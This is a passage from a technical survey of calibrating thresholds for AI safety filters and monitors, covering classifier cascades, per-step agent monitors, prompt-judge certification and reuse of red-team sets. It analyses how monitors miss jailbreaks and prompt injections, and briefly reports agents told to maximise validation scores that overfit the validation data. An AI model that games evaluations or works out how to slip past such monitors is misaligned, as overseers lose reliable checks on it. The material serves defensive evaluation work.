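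The refusal rates give a rough check on how much the two stages' flags overlap. Cunningham and colleagues had set both the exchange classifier and the cascade's second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% and the cascade refused 0.036%, although the cascade's second stage received only a tenth of the traffic. If the stages' flags were independent, the cascade should have refused about a tenth as much as the exchange classifier. The comparison is loose because the two systems use different models, but it suggests that the first stage escalated nearly everything the second stage would have flagged.

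A filter that averages scores can benefit from classifiers whose rankings are less correlated. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the small external classifier's ranking was less correlated with the probe's than with another external classifier's, and averaging its scores with the probe's stopped more attacks than either did alone. In a plain cascade, an attack gets through if the second classifier scores it too low, but in a weighted average a high probe score can make up for a low classifier score. An attack that the probe scores below t₁ still gets through, because it never reaches the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

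The paper gives no calibration sample size and no confidence interval for any threshold or flag rate, so none of these figures is a finite-sample guarantee. Sampling error is probably not the main problem for false alarms, because the order-statistic rule needs only 2,995 independent harmless exchanges for a 0.1% cap at a 5% failure probability, and WildChat has about a million conversations. The difference between WildChat and Anthropic's own users is a bigger source of error. The first two versions were both set to 0.1% on WildChat but refused 0.073% and 0.038% in production, so in this case the error favoured users. The first-stage threshold is harder to assess, since catching "the vast majority" of a red-team collection implies no particular miss rate on real attacks.

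Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any real attacks. Since attacks are rare, it is still a reasonable upper limit on false alarms. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the oldest version in the table, which refused 0.073%.

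### Calibrating on the wrong traffic

Setting the second stage's threshold, t₂, on ordinary traffic can cause too many refusals, because the exchanges that reach that stage are the suspicious ones. Suppose an operator wants to refuse at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges and the first stage escalates 10% of them. The second stage can then flag at most 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. If the operator sets t₂ at the score that 1% of ordinary traffic exceeds, and the first stage escalates every exchange that the second would flag, the second stage flags 10% of what it receives and the cascade refuses 1% of harmless traffic. On a service with a million harmless exchanges a day, that is 10,000 refusals instead of 1,000.

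There are two easy ways to avoid this. The operator can do what Anthropic did and set t₂ so that the second stage alone meets the full 0.1% cap on ordinary traffic. The cap then holds for any t₁, even one chosen later. Or the operator can freeze t₁, run the whole cascade on harmless exchanges, and give each exchange that isn't escalated the lowest possible score. Every exchange then has a single score, so the order-statistic rule applies unchanged. With 10,000 exchanges and a 5% failure probability, the rule allows four refusals. This second method can give a lower t₂, and so fewer misses, but the operator has to repeat the calibration whenever t₁ goes down.

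A related mistake is to add error rates that have different denominators. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give an example from question answering in which a stage accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of the 10 are wrong. The stage's error rate on the answers it accepts is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole system. Only the second figure can be added across stages, because it is a share of all 100 answers. In a safety filter, each missed attack gets through at exactly one stage, so the miss rate is m₁ plus the share of all harmful exchanges that the first stage flags and the second stage passes.

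### Stage by stage or jointly

Both stages add to the cascade's miss rate, so capping that rate depends on both thresholds. Suppose an operator has 1,000 independent harmful examples and wants the cascade to miss at most 5% of attacks, accepting a 5% chance that the true miss rate is higher.

Developers can calibrate a two-stage cascade one stage at a time by splitting the 5% miss limit and the 5% failure probability equally between the stages. Each stage may then miss at most 2.5% of attacks, with at most a 2.5% chance of exceeding that limit. With 500 example attacks for each stage, the order-statistic rule sets each threshold at the sixth-lowest score. The chance that either stage exceeds its limit is at most 5%, and if neither does, the cascade misses at most 5% of attacks.

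To calibrate jointly, they can tie the thresholds together, for example by deciding before seeing the data that t₁ will always be 0.3 below t₂. Each harmful example's score is the point at which the cascade stops flagging it as they raise the pair. They can then apply the rule once, to all 1,000 examples, with the full 5% limit and the full 5% failure probability.

| Method | Harmful examples | Position of the threshold | Average true miss rate |
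|---|---|---|---|
| Stage by stage, separate samples | 500 for each stage | 6th-lowest at each stage | at most 2.4% |
| Stage by stage, one shared sample | 1,000 | 16th-lowest at each stage | at most 3.2% |
| Jointly, thresholds tied together | 1,000 | 39th-lowest | 3.9% |

All three methods keep the miss rate within the promised 5%, but joint calibration comes closest to that limit. Being stricter than necessary on misses requires lower thresholds, which cause more escalations and false alarms. Joint calibration needs at least 59 harmful examples, while calibrating each stage on a separate sample takes at least 146 per stage, or 292 in total.

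The two stages can share a sample because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, even if the failures are related. Sharing works only if the operator sets each threshold using all 1,000 examples. If they set t₂ using only the examples that got past t₁, the choice of t₁ affects the data used to set t₂. Separate samples avoid this problem, but *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) handles a similar one without them. Its method sorts patients into ordered severity levels, sets thresholds one after another on the remaining scores, and adjusts α and δ to compensate. The R package *HNPclassifier* (2026) implements the method, with a separate α and δ for each type of error.

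Tying the thresholds together can exclude the best pair, which may not be 0.3 apart. *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing* (2026), which uses cascades to answer questions about documents, still ties its thresholds together. It builds the cascade on half of the labelled data, then shifts all the thresholds by a common offset, using the other half to check whether the whole cascade meets its accuracy target.

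In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) search more widely. Their system decides which documents match a description, first with a small model reading extracts, then with the same model reading the full text, and finally with a large model. They fix a grid of threshold pairs in advance and divide it into tracks, one for each value of the first threshold. They test the pairs in each track from strict to lenient until one fails. They divide δ among the tracks and choose the passing pair that needs the least computation.

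The same idea works for a safety filter. With ten possible values of t₁, each value is allowed a failure probability of 0.5%, and for each t₁ the rule sets t₂ at the 33rd-lowest of the 1,000 combined scores instead of the 39th. This is still more lenient than using separate samples, and the operator can pick whichever of the ten pairs raises the fewest false alarms on harmless data.

The guarantee from He and colleagues covers agreement with the large model, which can be wrong. An operator who treats the second stage's verdicts as the truth would have the same problem and couldn't measure that stage's misses at all.

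Calibrating a cascade stage by stage shows where it is failing. Sun and colleagues choose thresholds on one part of their data and then test each stage on its own held-out set. If any stage exceeds its share of the error budget, the system switches to a fallback chosen in advance. This gives the whole procedure a guarantee that holds on average. Their main comparison used a total budget of 45% wrong answers accepted, so it is little evidence of how the method would perform at the targets a safety filter needs. Separate limits also make it easier to replace one model, because the other stage can keep its threshold and guarantee.

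### Gemini's probe and the band between two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's cascade for spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade has two thresholds on a probe's score. The probe passes a prompt that scores below the lower threshold and flags one that scores above the upper threshold. Prompts in between go to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the final decision. Because the probe can flag a prompt by itself, the cascade's false-alarm rate can be higher than Flash's. Raising either threshold still lowers false alarms and raises misses.

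Using one score makes the best pair of thresholds easy to find. The search starts by sending every prompt to Flash. It then has the probe classify the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts instead, a few at a time, always taking the step that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. This works because the two thresholds act on opposite ends of the list of prompts ranked by score, so they don't interfere with each other. Anthropic's thresholds lack this independence because t₁ determines which exchanges t₂ applies to.

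One version had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The version with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as 3%. Sending more raised the error, because Flash makes some mistakes that the probe doesn't.

These thresholds come with no guarantee. The validation data included 8,283 ordinary short prompts and 483 short attack prompts. If the attacks were independent, the lowest miss rate that any threshold could guarantee with 95% confidence would be about 0.6%. Sample size was not the main limitation, though, since both Flash and the selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts in the test set. The paper's 95% error bars for its test results reflect the choice among 100 trained versions of the probe and, for Flash,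 the size of the test set. Most of the error bars overlap, so the paper warns against reading much into the ranking of the methods.

### More than two models

Research on longer cascades comes mostly from question answering, where a small model answers first and passes the question on if its confidence is too low. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a conformal prediction set, a list of candidate answers calibrated to include the correct one with probability at least 1 − α. If the list has just one answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, the question goes to the next model.

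With K models, the chance that the cascade accepts a wrong answer is at most Kα, because each model can add up to α. To keep the total within α, the operator has to calibrate each model to α/K. Dou and colleagues show that calibrating each model to α is enough if the guarantee still holds among the questions that stop at that model. Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't ensure this, because those questions are a selected group, like the escalated exchanges in a safety cascade.

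Dou and colleagues tested cascades of two models on multiple-choice questions. For the Llama models with α at 10%, the final list omitted the correct answer 13.0% of the time on one medical benchmark and 12.4% on a science benchmark. They say these overshoots are too large to be chance. Both rates are well under the 20% that the cautious bound allows, so the extra assumption appears to be wrong in some cases but not by much.

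They recommend at least 200 calibration examples for each model, which is enough for error rates of several percent but too few for most safety targets. For a cascade with K stages and a total miss rate of α, the average guarantee needs at least K/α − 1 harmful examples. With two stages and a total miss rate of 0.1%, that is 1,999 examples.

Adding a third model to a cascade may improve it little. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) chose the best cascades from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks of question answering, mathematics and coding, using nine ways of scoring confidence. Two-model cascades beat the best affordable single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

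Overfitting explains part of this. A search that allows more models can't do worse on the calibration data than a search limited to pairs, because it can still choose a pair, but its choices often did worse on the test data. When Bouchard removed overfitting by choosing and testing on the same questions, a third model still added less than a percentage point at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

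The other part of the explanation is that hard questions tend to be hard for every model. Bouchard simulated confidence scores that ranked a model's correct answers above its wrong ones 90% of the time. When the scores reflected only whether that model was right, adding a third model improved results on four benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.1 points. When the scores mostly reflected how hard the question was for all the models, the gains disappeared, because the cascade escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong.

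Bouchard didn't test safety filters, so the result may not apply to them. A filter whose second stage is very expensive might still save money by adding a stage in the middle. But if the filter refuses only when every stage raises a flag, an extra stage can only add misses unless the operator lowers the other thresholds. The extra stage also uses part of the error budget. With three stages calibrated on separate samples, the same 5% miss cap needs at least 244 harmful examples per stage, or 732 in total, compared with 292 for two stages and 59 for joint calibration.

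Letting models abstain adds more thresholds. A cascade of k models normally has k − 1 thresholds, because the last model always answers. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) add a threshold to every model below which the system declines to answer, for a total of 2k − 1, so a three-model cascade has five thresholds instead of two. Abstaining early saves money because the same questions tend to be hard for small and large models, so a small model's very low confidence often predicts that the large one would abstain too.

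Letting earlier models abstain, rather than only the last one, cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average across six benchmarks, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%. Zellinger and colleagues tuned the thresholds on about 300 examples, using a fitted model of how the confidence scores vary together. That is enough to find thresholds that do well on average, but a uniform bound would need far more.

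## Searching over many settings with the same data

Anyone building a filter is likely to try dozens of classifiers, judge prompts and pairs of thresholds on the same labelled examples, then keep whichever does best. Suppose an operator wants a miss rate of at most 10% and has 200 example attacks, but every candidate filter has a true miss rate slightly above 10%. The winner is then whichever candidate was luckiest on those 200 attacks.

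| Candidates tried | Winner's measured miss rate, on average | Chance that at least one passes a test for the 10% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 48% |
| 100 | 5.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | nearly 100% |

The last column uses the exact binomial test with a 5% failure probability. A filter passes this test if it misses at most 12 of the 200 attacks. The table assumes the candidates' mistakes are independent. Candidates that are rewordings of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller for them, but it's hard to know how much smaller.

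### Why a single threshold needs no correction

The order-statistic rule also chooses among thousands of possible thresholds, but its guarantee needs no correction. As the operator lowers t from the top under a false-alarm cap, the true false-alarm rate can only rise, so beyond some point every threshold is too low. The operator ends up with a bad threshold only if the sample looks good at that point, which has probability at most δ. Prompts have no such order, so each bad prompt has its own chance of looking good, and these chances add up.

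Even a single threshold t can need a correction if the error doesn't consistently rise or fall as t increases. For example, an operator might cap the share of flags that are false. Raising t removes true flags as well as false ones, so that share can go up or down.

### Learn Then Test

The simplest remedy is to freeze the best setting and test it once on a fresh sample, as with a tuned pair of thresholds. This works even when nobody could list the settings in advance, such as when an engineer rewrites a prompt by hand, but it leaves fewer examples for the search.

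The alternative is to test all the candidates on one sample, but strictly enough that their separate chances of error add up to at most δ (the union bound). For all N measured rates to be within ε of the true ones with probability 1 − δ, it's enough to have

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

A grid of 100 values for each of two thresholds has 10,000 settings. With ε and δ both at 0.05, a guarantee that covers all of them takes about 2,580 examples, compared with 738 for one setting. A million settings would take about 3,500.

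An operator who only needs a cap can do better with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For a yes-or-no error, it works as follows.

1. Before looking at the calibration sample, fix the list of N settings, the target α and the failure probability δ.
2. For each setting, count its errors, k, on the n examples. Compute the p-value, which is the chance that a filter with a true error rate of exactly α would make k errors or fewer.
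3. Certify settings by one of two rules. The Bonferroni rule certifies every setting with a p-value of at most δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing goes through the settings in an order chosen in advance, certifies each one with a p-value of at most δ, and stops at the first failure.
4. Deploy any certified setting, or none if the list of certified settings is empty.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting meets the target, so the operator can pick among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data. To cap both misses and false alarms, the operator uses the larger of a setting's two p-values, with no further correction.

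The Bonferroni rule costs less than one might expect. This table is for a 5% cap on misses and a 5% failure probability.

| Settings tested | Misses allowed in 1,000 attacks | Fewest attacks with which any setting could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 59 |
| 10 | 32 | 104 |
| 100 | 28 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 238 |

The choice of p-value can matter more than the number of settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simpler p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when the measured rate R̂ is below α. With 1,000 attacks, this p-value would allow only 11 misses for a single setting, and with 10,000 settings even a filter that missed no attacks would fail.

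Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for the number of settings. It can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The error doesn't have to rise or fall steadily along the order, but promising settings should come first. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with very short lists of recommendations, which are certain to meet the target, and lengthens them until a test fails. If no single order looks right, the operator can start from several places and divide δ among them, much as He and colleagues did with their tracks of threshold pairs.

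Angelopoulos and colleagues also use a version that moves a setting's share of δ to its neighbours once that setting is certified. They tested it on an image classifier with two thresholds, using a grid of about a million threshold pairs and 8,000 calibration images. With δ at 10%, the procedure broke its limits in about 10% of trials, the full rate that δ allows. Bonferroni typically fails much less often than δ allows, so it is stricter than necessary.

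### Choosing a method

If the settings have a natural order, fixed-sequence testing usually needs the fewest examples. For a short list without an order, such as ten prompts, Bonferroni works about as well as setting data aside. An operator with 1,000 attacks could test all ten prompts on the full set and allow 32 misses each, or choose a prompt using 500 attacks and test it on the other 500, allowing 16 misses. Both limits are 3.2%. With more than ten candidates, setting data aside allows a higher measured miss rate than Bonferroni, but the operator has to choose the prompt using half the data.

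*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) illustrates how a long list of thresholds can weaken a guarantee. Its filter removes doubtful claims from a model's descriptions of images, with the aim of capping the share of the remaining claims that are false. Removing a true claim can raise that share, so the paper corrects for up to 20,000 thresholds. With 400 calibration examples and Hoeffding's inequality, the correction loosens the guarantee from the 10% target to 17%. A preset list of 200 thresholds would have given 14.4%, and a fixed-sequence test would have kept the guarantee at 10%. The correction also assumes that the list was fixed beforehand, but the paper takes its list from the calibration scores.

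A preset grid may contain no good setting. Suppose a classifier gives every harmless request a score of 0.702 and every attack a score of 0.708. A threshold of 0.705 separates them perfectly, but every threshold on a grid with steps of 0.01 flags either everything or nothing. Real scores are less extreme, but many classifiers give the most suspicious inputs scores in a narrow band near 1. The operator can avoid this problem by placing the grid points at quantiles of the scores in a separate sample.

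The uniform bounds from pseudo-dimension also cover every value between the grid points. They suit an operator who can't fix a list or an order in advance and has no data to set aside, but they need far more examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that their uniform bound did poorly in practice, and they explain that it solves a harder problem than capping an error.

### Certifying a judge's prompt

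Some language models used as judges return only "block" or "allow", so the operator has no threshold to tune and has to search over prompts instead. In 2026, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applied Learn Then Test to this problem. Its simpler method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data and tests them on separate attacks with the Bonferroni rule. It then deploys the passing prompt that blocks the fewest harmless inputs.

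The other method, CRISP, keeps rewriting prompts in response to their results, so the list isn't fixed in advance. It uses Guess and Check, a technique from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), to limit the information the search gets from the protected attacks. For each new prompt, CRISP uses training data to guess an upper limit on the miss rate, then checks the guess against the protected attacks. If they support the guess, the search receives only that confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a rounded estimate, and later checks become stricter.

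The paper tested both methods with a 10% failure probability on four datasets. Two contained prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in or typed into a model's input to hijack it. For these, the paper used two judge models and target miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The other two datasets covered leaks of system prompts and of personal information, with a target miss rate of 30%. The number of attacks available for certification ranged from 140 to 903.

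Every certified prompt had a miss rate at or below its target on the test data. But CPS certified nothing in four of the 12 prompt-injection cases, three of them at the 10% target. Part of the reason is that the smaller prompt-injection dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) and still pass at the 10% target. Even a prompt that missed none couldn't have been certified for a target below about 3.5%.

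CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 cases, but some of the prompts were very strict. On the larger prompt-injection dataset, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a target of missing at most 10% of attacks, CRISP's prompt missed only 2%. It let through 58% of harmless inputs, while the CPS prompt let through 84%. The paper also re-split that dataset 50 times and ran CRISP with targets of 20% and 30%. No certified prompt exceeded its target, and the average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the targets allowed.

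### Targets that no threshold can certify

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, June 2026) examines a different kind of failure. Its systems answer a question only if a reliability score is high enough, and the target caps the error rate among the answers they give. Despite the title, the guarantee is the high-probability kind, and it comes from a fixed-sequence test over 200 preset thresholds.

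The study covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of at most 20%. The best of three statistical tests certified 80 of them, and the simplest, based on Hoeffding's inequality, certified 51. None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on test data in the main run.

Most of the failures had a simple cause, which was that the models were wrong too often. If a model's error rate is μ, and at most a share α of the answers it gives may be wrong, it has to withhold at least

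(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. A model that is wrong 24% of the time needs to withhold at least 15.6% to meet a 10% target, even if it withholds only wrong answers. More calibration data can't reduce this. A cap on a safety filter's miss rate has no such floor, because a filter can always meet it by flagging everything. The floor does apply if the operator instead caps the harmful share of what gets through.

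The order of the tests may explain some of the other failures. Testing starts at the strictest threshold that lets through at least 20 calibration answers, but certifying a 20% target with the Hoeffding test takes at least 38 answers, even if all of them are correct. If the first threshold lets through fewer than 38, the procedure stops there, however good the later thresholds are.

### Tuning without a guarantee

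In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) searched for good guardrails without any of these corrections. The system added up to four safety instructions and a harmfulness classifier to Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Combining the instructions with three filter modes gave 48 configurations. Abdulkadir scored each on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and 50 harmless prompts. Optuna, an automatic search tool, then tried 24 configurations on only ten prompts of each kind, and Abdulkadir re-scored the best five on all 50 prompts of each kind.

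Optuna found configurations about as good as the best from the full grid in about an eighth of the time. That shows the search was efficient, but not that the chosen guardrails would do as well on new prompts. With 50 requests, a measured attack success rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. One configuration with three safety instructions and no filter let through 54% of malware requests, compared with 48% for the unprotected model, and chance could easily explain the difference. Even if a configuration had blocked all 50 requests, a Bonferroni test over the 48 candidates could not have certified an upper bound on the attack success rate lower than about 13%.

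The same classifier also served as filter and judge, so any harmful answer it missed would count as safe. Abdulkadir acknowledges this problem and the small samples, and presents the work as a proof of concept.

### Reusing one red-team set for months

Suppose a team retunes its filter every month against the same 1,000 attacks. If engineers read the attacks that got through and change the filter to catch them, it will eventually catch nearly all 1,000, and its measured miss rate will be a poor estimate of its miss rate on new attacks. A Bonferroni correction for 12 monthly versions doesn't solve this, because July's version depends on what the team learned from the same attacks in June.

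Dwork, Feldman and colleagues began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), they simulated how severe it can be. They generated random labels and 10,000 variables unrelated to them, then kept 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels in both a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

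Reusing the same test data is much safer if the team learns very little each time. Suppose it submits one version a month and hears only whether that version passed. There is one possible version in January, two in February (one for each January result), four in March, and 4,095 over the year. With a 5% cap on the miss rate, a Bonferroni correction for all 4,095 allows 23 misses in 1,000 examples, compared with 38 for a single test. If the team saw the exact number of misses each month, there would be so many possible versions by December that the correction couldn't certify even one with no misses.

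Dwork and colleagues use this kind of counting in a method called SparseValidate. They also propose Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure. If not, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In the simulation, it prevented the false 63%. But the proven guarantee requires far more examples, about 55 million for 100 queries, a budget of ten, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% failure probability. They say the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

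Recent work on AI agents that improve software has returned to pass-or-fail feedback. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose up to eight changes to a classifier in each of 200 rounds. Their method reveals only which proposal it accepts, if any, and divides the allowed probability of failure among all possible histories of decisions. Every change it accepted was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those accepted by competing methods were not, and its final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor. The method guarantees only that each accepted version beats the one before, so a team with a cap on misses would still have to test for that separately.

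Reusing the same data doesn't always cause much overfitting. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight machine-learning tasks. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. For 50 attempts with at most seven improvements on 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. When the agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise their scores at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Engineers who read each missed attack and patch the filter against it have the same kind of access, so a team that wants to keep measuring with a red-team set should hide it from the people tuning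 the filter.

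## Setting the sensitivity of a monitor that scores every step

Some monitors score every token a model writes, every turn of a conversation, or every tool call an agent makes (a request to run a program, for example to send an email). They raise an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold t. Each extra step is another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that rarely causes one on a single step can still cause false alarms in far too many whole conversations or tasks, called episodes here.

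If each harmless step has a false-alarm rate of p, and the steps are independent, the false-alarm rate for an episode of k steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the results for a 5% rate per step.

| Steps in the episode | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless episodes with a false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Steps in the same episode are rarely independent. Without independence, the episode rate can be anywhere between p and the smaller of kp and 1. It equals p if every episode with a false alarm has one at every step, as when a nurse's conversation about overdoses sets off the monitor at every turn. It equals kp if no episode has more than one false alarm. For 20 steps with a 5% false alarm rate each, the range is 5% to 100%. As Gao points out, collecting more step-level data can't narrow this range, because the unit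 being measured is the step rather than the episode.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

A monitor raises at least one alarm during an episode if and only if the episode's highest score exceeds the threshold t. The operator can therefore reduce each episode to its highest score and use the rules for a single threshold.

1. Collect harmless episodes that resemble future ones, and let them run to the end without interruption.
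2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Set t on those scores with the order-statistic rule or conformal risk control, taking n as the number of episodes.
4. In use, compare each new score with t and raise an alarm at the first one above it.

Suppose an operator has 500 harmless agent tasks of 20 steps each. That makes 10,000 scores, but the sample size n is 500 because the cap on false alarms applies to tasks. To cap false alarms at 1% of tasks with a 5% failure probability, the operator can allow at most one of the 500 tasks to set off an alarm. A 0.1% cap would require at least 2,995 tasks.

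The steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to tool-using agents, requires exchangeability only across complete episodes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) calibrates on each run's highest score to detect robot failures.

The guarantee assumes that future episodes have the same mix of lengths as the calibration sample. If the steps are independent and t gives a 5% false-alarm rate on 20-step tasks, the rate is 9.8% on 40-step tasks and 40% on 200-step tasks. An operator whose agents take on longer tasks has to recalibrate even if the individual steps look the same as before.

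To cap misses, the operator first has to decide what counts as catching a harmful episode. Suppose an episode's four steps score 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the second and fourth are harmful.

| The monitor succeeds if it flags | Score to record for the episode | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| any step | the highest score | 0.9 |
| some step no later than the first harmful one | the highest score up to and including that step | 0.6 |
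| every harmful step | the lowest score among the harmful steps | 0.4 |

With t at 0.7, the monitor succeeds by the first definition and fails by the other two. The first definition may be enough if people review episodes afterwards. The second suits a monitor that ends a conversation before the user sees a harmful reply, and the third suits a gate that blocks single tool calls and lets the agent continue. In each case, the operator sorts the recorded scores of harmful episodes and sets t near the low end. The last two definitions also require someone to label individual steps.

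### Dividing the target by the number of steps

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves two guarantees for a gate on an agent's tool calls. Both cap the average share of episodes in which a call that violates the policy gets through. The first limits the miss rate on each violating call to α/H, where H is the largest number of calls in an episode, so the chance of at least one miss is at most α by the union bound. The second calibrates on whole episodes, using the lowest score among the violating calls in each, and has no factor of H.

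Dividing the target among the calls takes many more examples than calibrating on whole episodes. With a 5% target and 20 calls, the limit for each call is 0.25%, which requires at least 399 violating calls under the average guarantee, compared with at least 19 episodes when calibrating on whole episodes.

Dividing the target can also make the gate stricter than necessary. In Ray's simulation of 20 independent calls per episode, the share of unsafe episodes was only slightly below the target, at 4.9% for a 5% target and 18.2% for a 20% target. But if a judge tends to miss either all the violating calls in an episode or none of them, the share could be as low as 0.25% for a 5% target. The gate would then block more harmless calls than that target requires.

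Division still suits an operator who has many labelled calls but few complete episodes. It requires only that the violating calls be exchangeable with future violating calls, which Ray describes as a weaker condition than exchangeability of whole episodes. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the same two approaches for controlling false alarms in image generators, which build a picture over many steps.

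Some guarantees apply only to single steps. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, caps the expected rate of harmful actions per step. If that cap were 1%, up to 20% of 20-step tasks could still include a harmful action.

Even without any division, a small sample can make a target unreachable. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. Only 35 were violations, and Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations. A 5% miss target needs 19, so all 23 judges' thresholds blocked everything. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma 2 9B, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

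### Thresholds that change from step to step

Normal scores can change during an episode. Suppose an agent's harmless steps score about 0.2 while it reads files and about 0.6 once it starts editing them. A single threshold has to be above 0.6, so a score of 0.5 while the agent is reading doesn't set off an alarm, even though it is very unusual at that point. For this reason, *ReAP* (2026), a monitor for robot failures, uses thresholds that vary with time.

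A threshold that varies by step can still have a guarantee for the whole episode. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses functional conformal prediction, which first estimates the typical score and its usual spread at each step from one group of successful episodes. For each episode in a second group, it finds the step where the score is furthest above the typical level, relative to the spread. It then sets the threshold from these largest deviations, just as a single threshold is set from each episode's highest score. This takes more data than a single threshold because the operator has to split the episodes into two groups and needs enough long ones to estimate what is typical at late steps.

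Setting a separate 5% threshold at each step, without looking at whole episodes, brings back the original problem. *ReAP* tests both kinds of threshold, indexed by step number, share of the task completed, or stage. The share completed is useful only if the operator knows in advance how long an episode will last, which is rarely true of conversations. *ReAP* also raises an alarm when either of two scores crosses its threshold. If each score has a 5% false-alarm rate over an episode, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

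### One threshold against sequential tests

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with e-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. They set the single threshold with the conformal risk control rule for the average guarantee, and separately with an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate for the high-probability guarantee.

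At each step, e-valuator divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in an episode that goes wrong by their probability in an episode that goes right. In episodes that go right, the true ratio averages 1 at every step. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the episode lasts. The "anytime" version therefore raises an alarm at 1/α, with no correction for the number of steps. The true ratio is unknown, so e-valuator trains a classifier for each step to estimate it, and errors in these estimates can break the guarantee. The "PAC" version applies the episode calibration described above to the estimated ratio, setting the cut-off from the highest value in each of a set of held-out successful episodes.

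The comparison used three collections of data.

| Data | What the monitor should catch | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH problems, solved step by step | wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that grades reasoning steps |
| Anthropic's red-team conversations | successful attacks | Llama Guard, a safety classifier, reading the conversation so far |
| FineHarm, single exchanges | harmful replies | a small Qwen model trained to detect harm token by token |

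Two models solved the mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral 7B got 26% right.

All the monitors met their false-alarm guarantees except the anytime version of e-valuator, which exceeded its limit on Mistral's answers at targets of 5% and 10%.

On mathematics, the anytime version caught the most wrong answers at strict targets, but it also exceeded its false-alarm limit there. The PAC version caught about as many wrong answers as the single threshold with the high-probability guarantee. The PAC version caught the most attacks in the red-team conversations, while the single thresholds caught the most harmful replies in FineHarm.

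The quality of the score made a bigger difference. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the scoring model had trained on similar data, but stayed below 80% on the red-team conversations. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics grader with Mistral's own token probabilities, which took almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to about 50%.

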